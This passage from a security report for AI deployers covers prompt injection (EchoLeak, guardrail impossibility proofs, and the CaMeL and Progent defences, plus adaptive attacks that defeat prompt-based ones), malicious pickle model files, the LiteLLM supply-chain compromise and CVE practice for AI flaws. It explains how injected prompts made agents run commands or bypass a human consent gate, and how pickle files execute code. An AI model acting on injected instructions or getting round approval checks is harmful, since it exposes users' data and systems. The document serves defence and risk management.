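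Each repair closed one route but left the underlying cause in place, because the model still received instructions and documents in a single stream. David C rejects the comparison with SQL injection for this reason. A database can keep a query separate from a customer's name because SQL has a formal grammar. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that ordinary language has no such grammar. They cite other researchers who took measurements and found that neither prompting nor further training reliably makes a model keep instructions separate from data.

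David C would rather compare prompt injection to the confused deputy problem than to SQL injection. A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually fix one, but David C thinks a language model is "inherently confusable", so its users have to reduce the chance and impact of an attack and decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Attackers had used SQL injection since the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010, when websites had come to depend on databases but most had not yet protected them. Prompt injection may follow the same course, because companies are now adding language models to their products before protecting those products against attack.

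### NIST's proof and its limits

A mathematical argument supports the same conclusion, although it establishes less than the headlines suggested. On 9 June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev about guardrails, the rules and filters meant to keep an AI system within its owner's policy. In the announcement, Vassilev summarised the result as showing that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". The paper, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved.

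Vassilev first assumes an ideal AI system, with unlimited computing power and prompts of any length. Its owner's policy forbids some prompts, and there are infinitely many of these because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless words. A "checker" represents all the guardrails together and accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of that statement.

The argument uses the statement that no program of length *n* or less can output a certain forbidden prompt. This is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because there are only finitely many programs that short and each outputs at most one prompt. Suppose that, for a large *n*, the checker could verify the statement for some prompt. Someone could then write a program that tries every prompt with every proof until the checker accepts one, and outputs that prompt. Apart from a fixed part, this program contains only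 the number *n*, which takes up about log₂ *n* bits, so the program is much shorter than *n*. It would therefore output a prompt that no program of its length can output, which is a contradiction. So for large *n* the checker can never verify the statement, even where it is true.

A second theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length. It assumes that there are far fewer guardrails than possible forbidden prompts and that the system has every algorithm that outputs text up to the permitted length.

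Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy. But the statement that defeats the checker is about how complex a prompt is, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing that. For example, a filter that blocked everything would stop every attack, though it would make the system useless. The written proof doesn't show that a filter must know a prompt's complexity to block it. It also doesn't establish how many prompts would get through or how hard they would be to find. Vassilev acknowledges that the proof doesn't show attackers how to create such prompts, and recommends that defenders keep searching for new ones and update their guardrails to cover them.

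Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) define the limits more exactly in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. If a model can produce any text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether each possible text breaks the policy. An algorithm can do this for a list of banned phrases, but not for a ban on all programs that would do something harmful when run, so any filter enforcing that ban will be wrong about infinitely many outputs. This does not set a minimum error rate, because those outputs might almost never occur.

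If outputs have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, so a perfect filter exists in principle, though nobody may know how to build it. The same is true of prompts of limited length, so Vassilev's second theorem is hard to read as ruling out perfect guardrails for real systems. Amer and colleagues also caution that an agent that reads documents does not automatically meet the assumptions of their theorems. The proofs therefore don't settle whether prompt injection can ever be fixed. It is better to plan for it to persist because models read instructions and data as a single stream of text, and because past defences have been broken.

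However, their work shows that deployers can perfectly enforce a list of forbidden actions with a monitor that checks every action before it happens and can stop it. The monitor does not have to assess the text that led to the action.

### Designing for an assistant that can be fooled

David C likewise recommends safeguards that run as ordinary code and limit what the system can do. For the insurer's claims assistant, the simplest is least privilege. While reading a claimant's PDF, the assistant could have access only to that claim, so an injected instruction could not make it collect other customers' files.

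Another approach separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted data. In CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, a planning model turns the user's request into a short program that fixes the steps and the tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that a second, quarantined model processes the untrusted data and cannot influence the order of the steps. CaMeL also labels data with its source and permitted recipients, and ordinary code checks the labels before a tool acts. An email like the EchoLeak one could still produce a misleading summary, but it should not be able to redirect the assistant.

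The separation works less well when the action is supposed to depend on the outside text, as when a user asks an assistant to read an email and add any meeting proposed in it to the calendar. Some systems then ask the user to approve the action. Narisetty and colleagues note that an attacker can try to deceive the user too, and that frequent requests lead to approval fatigue. The insurer could require approval only for letters and payments, so that claims handlers have few enough requests to read each one properly.

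Output restrictions block the route data takes out of the system. Amazon dealt with a similar flaw in Amazon Q for Business, its workplace assistant, by no longer displaying any links. This is less convenient for users but more robust than Microsoft's original filter, which had to recognise each link it was meant to remove.

### How the defences did in tests

Early tests made some defences look much better than they were. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two that work by changing the prompt. One uses special markers to show the model which text to trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for AI agents that use tools, succeeded as little as 1% of the time. When the researchers used software that kept searching for wording that worked, the rate rose above 95% for both defences. Human testers also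 made 265 successful attacks on the first and 178 on the second.

Newer models resist prompt injection better, but persistence still helps attackers. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes a November test in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust model. It withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, and 66% when the attacker had the full budget.

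Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared several defences on *INFUSE*, a benchmark for agents that work through a computer's command line. They ran 19 models on 40 tasks, such as debugging and setting up software, and planted instructions in the files and other material the agents would read. Without defences, 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. They then tested defences on five models, using tasks where the agents were especially vulnerable. Without defences, 58.2% of attacks succeeded on these tasks. Telling the model explicitly to ignore injected instructions cut this to 14.3%, and marking where each piece of text came from cut it to 25.7%. Two separate guard models, built to screen chat conversations, left it at about 44%.

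The explicit instructions took little effort to add, but their effect on usefulness varied. Under attack, one model completed 42 percentage points more of its tasks with them, and another completed 17 points fewer. The attacks were also mostly fixed in advance, as they were when the markers achieved 1%. Deployers should add such instructions, but it would be unwise to rely on the 14.3% result against an attacker who keeps trying.

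Controls outside the model have resisted attacks better so far, though researchers have tested them less severely and they can be expensive to run. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the developers of CaMeL, one such control, reported no successful injections of the kinds it is designed to stop. It completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and processed nearly three times as much text. The developers also found ways information could still leak, for example through errors that an attacker deliberately triggers.

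Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and how. They ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, three times on banking, Slack and office tasks from AgentDojo. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to fool the model that writes Progent's rules succeeded only 2.6% of the time, perhaps because its gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. But with Progent, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a model. All four researchers work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on the same principle, and they say that testing one weak model and one hand-written attack proves little.

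Such controls also have to suit the agent's work. In the INFUSE tests, Nguyen and colleagues gave each agent a single command-line tool for everything from reading files to contacting other services. A rule that allows or forbids a whole tool would not help much there.

*Twin Agent* (2026) describes a method that is meant to separate an agent from untrusted material with less loss of usefulness. One agent explores the material and passes short hints to a second agent, which does the work and never receives the original text. This preserved much of the undefended agent's usefulness and substantially reduced successful attacks. Designers can adjust the balance between usefulness and security by changing how much the hints may contain, but the method has no formal security guarantee.

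The best result came from an output restriction. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks from a system that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The testers had planted those secrets, though, and a filter can search for a known password more easily than for every possible wording of a confidential business plan.

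### Recording a flaw that stays open

A deployer needs two records for a case like EchoLeak. The first covers the CVE identifier, and the security team can close this record after filing Microsoft's notice with the date of the fix and a note that the evidence comes from the supplier. The second covers prompt injection in the assistant and stays open as long as the assistant reads text from outsiders.

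Amer and colleagues suggest what the second record should contain. Where no filter can be perfect, they want a policy to state which errors it tolerates, how often, under what use and against what kind of attacker, and who reviews the cases that go wrong. Those people also need the authority to suspend the system. The insurer's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the claims assistant |
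|---|---|
| Weakness | Prompt injection through claimants' emails and attachments; no complete fix exists |
| Worst likely result | The assistant reveals another customer's file, or drafts a letter that misstates a claim |
| Mitigations | Access to one claim at a time; no outside links or images in answers; a claims handler approves every letter |
| Evidence | Attack success rate in the latest test, with the date, the model version, the number of attempts and whether the attacker could adapt |
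| Tolerated errors | No access to other claims and no unapproved letters, because ordinary code enforces both; a stated rate of misleading summaries |
| Owner | The head of claims, who can disconnect the assistant from email |
| Review | Every quarter, and whenever the provider changes the model, someone adds a tool or data source, or researchers publish a relevant attack |

The insurer may not learn of every model change, so it should ask the provider for notice and repeat a small set of tests on a schedule. It should also log what the assistant reads, writes and does, as far as the product allows. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to get an injection right, so a run of failed tool calls may be the first sign of an attack. If the head of claims cannot accept the remaining risk, David C advises considering doing that job without a language model.

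## PyTorch model files and the LiteLLM package: harmful code in downloaded components

Unlike Copilot's customers, who use a model that Microsoft runs, an organisation that runs a model itself has to download the model file and the software around it, usually from public sites where anyone can publish. Either download can contain an attacker's code. Model files for PyTorch, a widely used framework for building and running neural networks, can run code on the machine that opens them. In March 2026, attackers published two harmful releases of LiteLLM under the project's own name. LiteLLM is a popular package that connects programs to AI models.

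### Why opening a model file can run code

A trained model is held in memory as a set of Python objects, mostly large arrays of weights. To share the model, its developer must save these objects to a file. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* explains that the framework's save and load functions by default use pickle, Python's built-in tool for storing almost any kind of object.

A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding saved objects, which a small interpreter inside Python carries out one by one. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can use these instructions. One instruction imports a Python function by name and places it on a stack, the interpreter's working memory. Others place arguments there, and one called REDUCE then calls the function with those arguments. Normally the function might assemble an array of weights. An attacker can instead name `posix.system`,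 which passes a command to the operating system, and supply their own command as the argument. The command runs during loading, before the user's program receives the model.

Pickle is designed to work this way, so there is no flaw to patch. Python's developers warn that pickle is not secure and tell users to open only data they trust. Anyscale took much the same position on Ray, and people who download models from strangers are no more likely than Ray's users to follow the advice.

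### The restricted mode and its flaws

In November 2022, PyTorch's developers added `weights_only=True`, a setting that makes loading pickle files safer. It allows only the functions needed to rebuild plain arrays and a few basic types, and blocks all other imports. PyTorch 2.6 made it the default.

The restriction also blocks some harmless models. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only as pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model would not load in restricted mode. Users downloaded these repositories 79.6 million times in one month. A user can approve extra functions, but has to judge which ones are safe. The maintainers of Flair, a language-processing library, switched the restriction off in their own code so that their models would load, and Flair users could easily be unaware of this.

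In April 2025 it emerged that the restricted mode was also unsafe. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025), the researcher Ji'an Zhou showed that a model file could still run code with `weights_only=True`. The flaw, CVE-2025-32434, exposed users of every version up to 2.5.1, including those who had followed PyTorch's own security advice. Version 2.6.0, which was already available, fixed it. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025) lists a severity score of 9.3.

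Other projects had relied on that advice. The maintainers of vLLM, a program for serving language models, had turned on the restricted mode to block malicious model files. Corgea's *Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass with PyTorch < 2.6.0* reproduces the advisory they later issued to warn that this did not protect anyone running an older PyTorch. A scanner that checked only the vLLM version would have missed machines that were still vulnerable.

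The flaw may be harder to use than its score suggests. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes an attempt to build four standard attacks on it, which produced only part of one. The code from that attempt ran when someone used the model, not when they loaded it, so a safety test that only opens the file would not have caught it.

A second flaw in the restricted mode, CVE-2026-24747, followed in January 2026. MITRE (2026) describes a crafted file that corrupts memory and could lead to code execution. The GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) lists a severity score of 8.8. CISA had seen no exploitation when it assessed the flaw three days after publication. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed it. Organisations can handle both flaws through ordinary patching, because each has a list of affected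 versions and a release that fixes it.

### A format that stores only data

Hugging Face released a different file format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file starts with a short header that lists each array's name, number type, shape and position in the file. The rest of the file is the numbers, which the loader copies into memory. The format has no way to name a function to call. Kellas and colleagues note that independent auditors have reviewed the format.

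The model's structure must then come from elsewhere, usually a library the user has already installed. Some publishers supply their own Python code for this, and a safe weights file does not protect a user who agrees to run that code.

Pickle is becoming less common among new models. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Among popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, Qin and colleagues found pickle in 929 of 10,023, or 9.3%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers repositories of every age and relies on file extensions. Older pickle models remain in heavy use, and publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle version beside it. The most popular recent pickle model that Qin and colleagues found came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million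 monthly downloads.

### How many files are harmful, and what scanners miss

Harmful files make up a tiny share of uploads. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, checked 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, a rate of about one in 2,600 for that site. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* reports a similar rate, with 23 malicious files among 77,974 from repositories last updated in 2025.

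Ali and Case describe only two of their 41 as real-world malware. One collected information about the computer and sent it out. The other was labelled as a version of the Qwen2 language model, which should have needed about 300 MB of weights, but the file was 10.2 kB. Opening it gave the attacker a reverse shell, a connection for running commands on the victim's machine. The file had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it.

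Most scanners read a file without running it and look for functions on a list of dangerous ones. An attacker can choose a function that isn't on the list, or package the file in a format that PyTorch can open but the scanner cannot. The reverse shell file used an old packaging format for this purpose. Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, runs the model and monitors its requests to the operating system.

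| Scanner | Share of Ali and Case's 41 malicious models caught | Malicious models missed in Qin and colleagues' test | Harmless models flagged in Qin and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 29% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 56% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 80% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| ModelAudit | 93% | Not tested | Not tested |

Qin and colleagues used 92 malicious and 959 harmless models, and their rates leave out files that a scanner failed to open. ModelScan failed to open about a fifth of the files, so its results look better than what a user would experience. ModelShield had found the 41 models used in the other test, which favours ModelShield but doesn't favour any of the four scanners over the others.

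Results also depend heavily on how researchers run a tool. Ali and Case found that Fickling caught 2 of 84 malicious files in a collection of models that Kellas and colleagues assembled. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* reports that Fickling caught every malicious file in nearly the same collection. Ali and Case's version could not read PyTorch's archives, while the other study seems to have used a Fickling feature that checks files as they load.

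False alarms are a bigger daily problem than missed files. Ali and Case ran all four scanners on 10,000 models and got 565 warnings, 8 of which were correct. A security team would have had to dismiss about 70 harmless models for each malicious one. Hugging Face's labels have the same weakness. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 popular model files that the site had marked "unsafe" and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that used an ordinary Python function for a legitimate purpose.

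Running the model in a test environment produces fewer false alarms but misses some malicious files. ModelShield flagged none of the 252 harmless files in Kellas and colleagues' collection, but it missed 37 of the 84 malicious ones. Most of the missed files only printed a message or wrote a harmless file, but four were built for Windows and had no effect on the Linux test machine. ModelShield also missed 3 of the 8 malicious files among the 10,000.

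Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, works out what the pickle instructions would do and uses a language model to judge whether this looks like normal loading. It caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. With a different language model, it missed 24 of the malicious files, most of which were harmless demonstrations of an attack. An attacker could also plant a prompt injection in the model file to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted the one such attempt that Qin and colleagues describe, but this is weak evidence because tests against fixed attacks have made other defences look stronger than they were.

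### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM gives programs a single way to call models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers. A server that runs it tends to hold keys for all those providers. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) puts LiteLLM's downloads at 95 million in the month before the attack. Most users get it from PyPI, the public site that supplies Python packages.

On 24 March 2026, two harmful versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, appeared on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces them to Trivy, an open-source security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its automated release process. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM believes they used it to steal publishing credentials. They then uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, bypassing the release process. The harmful code was never in LiteLLM's public source code on GitHub. *litellm pypi packages compromised,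 infostealer added* (Coopersmith, 2026), posted to a security mailing list the same day, reported that the Trivy attack was spreading to other packages.

The code searched for cloud and database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, and Kubernetes tokens. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. In version 1.82.7, the harmful code was in the part of the package that runs the LiteLLM server. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python processes every time it starts, so the theft could begin even if no program on the machine used LiteLLM.

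According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, a mistake by the attackers made the added file keep starting new copies of itself until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, an AI company, whose researchers then found the malware. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how someone using the project owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub while hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam. Anyone who relied on the project's own page for news could have concluded that the problem was minor.

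Accounts conflict on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says they became available at 10:39 UTC and PyPI blocked them about 40 minutes later, and its founders repeat this in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). Integrity360 puts the block at 13:38, three hours after the start, and FutureSearch's discovery at 11:48, after LiteLLM's 40 minutes would have ended. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems, and that is the safer window to use. At the previous month's average rate, users would have downloaded LiteLLM about 88,000 times in 40 minutes and nearly 400,000 times in three hours, though many of those downloads would have been of older, clean versions.

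### When a quick update is the danger

The organisations that upgraded PyTorch soonest were the safest from its flaws. With LiteLLM, however, those that updated automatically were the most exposed on the morning of 24 March, while those still on version 1.82.6 were safe. Upgrading PyTorch removes the flaws, but attackers can still use stolen passwords after an organisation uninstalls LiteLLM, so its maintainers told affected users to replace every credential that had been on the machine.

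Version pinning, which tells the installer to fetch one exact version instead of the newest, protected many users. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the whole server, pinned its components and was unaffected. Pins also have to cover indirect components, because some victims got LiteLLM only through another package that depended on it. For a model on Hugging Face, a pin should name the exact revision of the repository, since a publisher can replace a file without changing its name.

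A pinned version that nobody updates keeps its old flaws, so a team that had pinned PyTorch 2.5.1 for stability would have kept CVE-2025-32434. As a compromise, an organisation can wait until a new release has been public for some days before accepting it. A one-day wait would have avoided the harmful LiteLLM versions. But attackers tried to exploit the March 2026 Langflow flaw within about 20 hours of its disclosure, so it is dangerous to delay urgent fixes, even by a period that is sensible for routine releases.

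Organisations can delay routine releases and install security fixes sooner, once someone has confirmed that the fix addresses a published advisory and that the package matches the project's public source code. Comparing the package with the source code would have exposed both harmful versions, and LiteLLM later used this method to check its earlier releases, from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6. Waiting also depends on someone else installing or examining the release first, as FutureSearch did by accident.

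### Signing and quarantine

A digital signature lets a user check who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The publisher computes a hash of the file and signs it with a private key, and the user verifies the signature with the matching public key. If a model consists of many files, the publisher can sign a list of their hashes. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. LiteLLM has signed its Docker images since version 1.83.0.

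A signature would have helped against the LiteLLM attack only if the attackers had not also obtained the signing key and users had refused unsigned packages. A signature also cannot show that the publisher is honest or competent. The maker of the fake Qwen2 model could have signed it with their own key.

Few developers currently seem to check the models they use. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) tracked 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged as unsafe, and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in the code of at least one open-source project. Many of the flags may be false alarms, given how scanners perform, but the study also found no recurring pattern in this code of verifying where a model came from.

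Quarantine covers some of what signatures leave open. Staff download a new model to an isolated machine that has no passwords on it and no route to the internet, and release it for general use only after checks. The evidence on scanners suggests what those checks should include:

- Prefer a safetensors version, and compare the file's size with what a model of that kind should need.
- Run more than one scanner, and have someone look at how the file uses any function they flag.
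- Use the model as well as loading it, because 19 of Ali and Case's 41 malicious models did nothing until then.
- Match the test machine's operating system and libraries to the real one.

If the model is available only as a pickle file, the team can convert it to safetensors on the isolated machine, where any hidden code can do little damage.

### What an AI bill of materials records

When the news about LiteLLM broke, every organisation using AI software needed to know whether it had installed version 1.82.7 or 1.82.8, either directly or as part of other software. A bill of materials, which lists software components, is meant to record this. PyPA (2026), the group behind Python's packaging tools, gave the two versions an identifier, PYSEC-2026-2, that software can match against the list. The list has to show what was on each machine on 24 March, so organisations need to keep dated copies.

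The two dominant formats are CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. CycloneDX treats a model as a type of component and attaches a "model card" with its task, architecture, datasets, test results and limitations. SPDX has fields for how a model was trained, its settings and its known limits. It also has separate fields for datasets, such as how the data was collected and whether it includes sensitive personal information, and it can link a model to its training data.

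Governments have focused on the minimum that a list of software components should contain. In 2021 the NTIA, a US agency, set out seven elements for ordinary software: supplier, component name, version, other identifiers, dependencies, the list's author and when it was written. In August 2025 CISA proposed further elements, including a hash of each component. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies began work on an equivalent for AI the same year. The EU Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to keep a software bill of materials, and EU banks must keep a register of their technology suppliers.

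Suppose the insurer downloads a small model that sorts incoming claims documents by type. Its entry might look like this:

| Field | Example entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Name and revision | claims-doc-sorter, revision 4f9c21 | Which model are we running? |
| Supplier | A named university laboratory | Whom do we contact about a problem? |
| Hash | SHA-256 value of the weights file | Is this the file we tested? |
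| File format | safetensors | Can opening the file run code? |
| Base model | A named open model, with its revision | Does a problem found in the original affect us? |
| Training data | Two named public datasets, with versions | Did this model learn from a dataset now known to be bad? |
| Dependencies | PyTorch 2.13.0 and other libraries | Does a newly announced software flaw affect us? |
| Signature | Valid; checked 1 December 2026 | Did the named supplier publish this file? |

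The entry names the training datasets but cannot show whether someone poisoned them. If researchers later find poisoned examples in one of the datasets, the insurer can quickly find every model trained on it. The entry also cannot reveal a backdoor added to the weights before publication, because the published hash would match the tampered model.

The insurer also has to trust the supplier for much of the entry. It can compute the hash and check the library versions itself, but it has no practical way to confirm which data the laboratory used. It can verify even less about a hosted model, because it never receives the weights to hash.

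## CVE and the National Vulnerability Database: naming and scoring AI flaws

An AI bill of materials lists the components the insurer runs. To learn that one has a flaw, the insurer also needs a public record that its software can match against that bill. For conventional software, this is usually a CVE identifier with a severity score and a list of affected products. Many AI flaws never receive an identifier. Since April 2026, the insurer can no longer count on the US government to add a score and a product list for many of those that do.

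### Who decides, and by what test

The supplier of a product usually decides first whether a flaw in it gets an identifier. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) call this the right of first refusal. It belongs to the CNA whose scope fits the product best, which for EchoLeak was Microsoft. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not reply within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. If the Root decides the flaw is a vulnerability, it must have another CNA assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. If the flaw is still secret and the supplier's CNA decides it is not a vulnerability, the finder has to go through a dispute process.

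The CVE rules define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions or behaviour that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) must not decide whether to assign an identifier based solely on the type of technology, and the rules give artificial intelligence and machine learning as examples. A CNA therefore cannot reject a report merely because the product is a language model, but it can reject one that involves no security harm. A CNA that cannot reach a clear decision should assign an identifier, so that people have a name for the problem. CNAs should also assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists, which matters for prompt injection.

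Applied to the kinds of flaw in this and earlier sections, the rules point to these answers:

| Flaw | Does it get an identifier? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A server runs a stranger's code, as Langflow did | Yes | It is an exploitable weakness in a product |
| A login is off by default, as in Ray | Usually | Insecure defaults should count, but a CNA may exempt well-documented, widely known ones |
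| An injected prompt makes an agent run commands | Yes, for the agent software | The attacker gains access they should not have |
| A new wording gets past an injection filter | Usually not by itself | Bypassing an inherently imperfect detector should not count, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or badly implemented |
| A chatbot states something false | No | There is no security impact |
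| Attackers tamper with a real package, as with LiteLLM | Possibly | CNAs may count products that someone has modified to become malicious |
| A fake model contains only malware | No | General-purpose malicious code must not count |

Another CVE rule covers products that are vulnerable because of how they use a shared product. Each gets its own identifier if there is a secure way to use the shared product; otherwise, one identifier covers them all. Language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data, but designs such as CaMeL suggest that developers can build on them fairly safely. That would favour a separate identifier for each vulnerable application.

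### The argument over identifiers for models

The CVE Program's AI working group takes a similar view. In October 2025 it presented a draft playbook on when to assign identifiers for problems such as prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025). The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves.

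NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest case for this position. NVIDIA sorts most proposed model CVEs into three groups: flaws in the software that loads or serves the model; supply-chain problems, such as tampered weights, which NVIDIA would track by other means; and statistical properties of models, such as a tendency to memorise training data.

NVIDIA suggests asking whether the model has failed at its intended job in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that a CVE identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no. For example, an attacker who can send enough queries can copy much of a model's behaviour. The model is answering as designed, and the weakness is that the service allowed unlimited queries or returned too much detail. An identifier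 would be more useful for the service, because it would direct the owner to the missing limit, than for the weights, because it is already known that models can be copied.

NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for deliberately poisoned models. A backdoored weights file is a specific object that a deployer can look for and delete.

The comparison with databases is the weakest part of the argument. NVIDIA says that when an attacker extracts data through SQL injection, the fault lies with the application that passed on the query, since the database worked as designed. But David C's objection to comparing prompt injection with SQL injection applies here too, because a developer who builds on a language model can do everything right and still only reduce the risk.

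Others want to track flaws in models directly. ModelOriented's *Introduction to the database Vulnerabilities and Exposures AI models* describes a registry of weaknesses in openly available models. The registry is meant to show developers which attacks to test for, users what problems to expect from a particular model, and researchers which techniques work. AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* proposes the minimum changes needed to reuse the CVE process for machine-learning flaws that fall outside the classic definition of a vulnerability. Its author acknowledges that the original paper left out the drawbacks, mostly because nobody had tested the process.

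NVIDIA's second question is a good test, but more model flaws might pass it than NVIDIA expects. If one version of a model revealed personal data far more readily than the next, deployers could act on that information by switching versions. But an identifier would add little for a weakness that all models share, and the open record the insurer already keeps for prompt injection is more useful.

### Prompt injection as a type of flaw

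Every CVE record must state the type or cause of the flaw, preferably with a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's list of weakness types. Prompt injection has had its own number, *CWE-1427*, since November 2024. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model cannot distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions.

MITRE classes this as a form of command injection and rates input sanitisation (removing dangerous content) as highly effective. That holds when the input has a fixed format, as in MITRE's example, where a program asks for two CWE numbers and has a chatbot explain the difference between them. An attacker adds an instruction to write a poem in the style of a pirate. The developer can block this by accepting only the letters "CWE", a hyphen and some digits. But a claimant's letter to an insurer has no fixed format,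 so a similar check would reject every genuine letter too.

By mid-November 2026, 29 CVE records used this number, according to *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. One record covers a flaw in an Amazon toolkit for building agents. GCVE's *Prompt injection bypasses shell tool consent gate in Strands Agents Tools* (2026) explains that a crafted prompt could switch off the step in which a person approves commands and let the agent run any command on its host machine. Amazon assigned the identifier itself and fixed the flaw in version 0.8.0. In October, GitLab also assigned an identifier to a flaw in its own code-hosting software and fixed it. The flaw could have let one user's text cause commands to run under another user's name. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab*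 (2026) lists the affected and corrected versions.

Ordinary patch management works for flaws like these. The suppliers could name a faulty release and a repaired one because they were fixing the software around the model. The repairs did not make the models better at recognising an injected instruction.

The 29 records do not include every prompt injection flaw with a CVE identifier. MITRE advises that indirect injection, where the text comes from an untrusted third party, may belong under a different CWE number.

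### Counting AI flaws

Two attempts to count AI-related CVEs gave very different totals. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a group of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. Some agents proposed a category for each record and others critiqued it. The agents classified about 1.57% of the records (roughly 2,000) as relevant to AI. Two-thirds of these were traditional flaws in the AI supply chain. The remaining third, 0.52% of all the CVEs, involved the kinds of attacks on AI in NIST's taxonomy, such as poisoning and prompt injection.

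Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counted 2,130 AI CVEs in 2025 alone, 4.42% of all CVEs that year. The count includes flaws in graphics processors and in MCP servers, which connect models to outside tools, so the gap may come largely from what each study treated as AI.

Maugeri's 0.52% is weak evidence that attacks on models are rare, because a CVE list can include only what somebody reported and a CNA accepted, and many attacks on models fall outside its rules. Maugeri found few records for some categories in NIST's taxonomy, and recommended that future studies read full security advisories as well as the short CVE descriptions.

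The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by a US non-profit, is meant to cover more of these failures, but it is small. In early 2026 Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports in it. A relaunch then added 277 reports. AVID's *Database* shows that the first 58 reports in its 2026 list are copies of CVE records, including the one for Langflow's 2025 flaw. The next 66 mostly describe jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content its developer has forbidden. The next reports are results from garak, an automated testing tool, with a separate report for each test it ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.

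AVID uses "report" for a single documented occurrence and "vulnerability" for a recurring failure. It has stopped adding vulnerabilities for now because, as Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID*, the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. A deployer can use the database to find attacks worth trying on its own system. It is less useful for automated scanning, because many of the jailbreak reports list only "multiple models".

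### Reporting a flaw to the vendor

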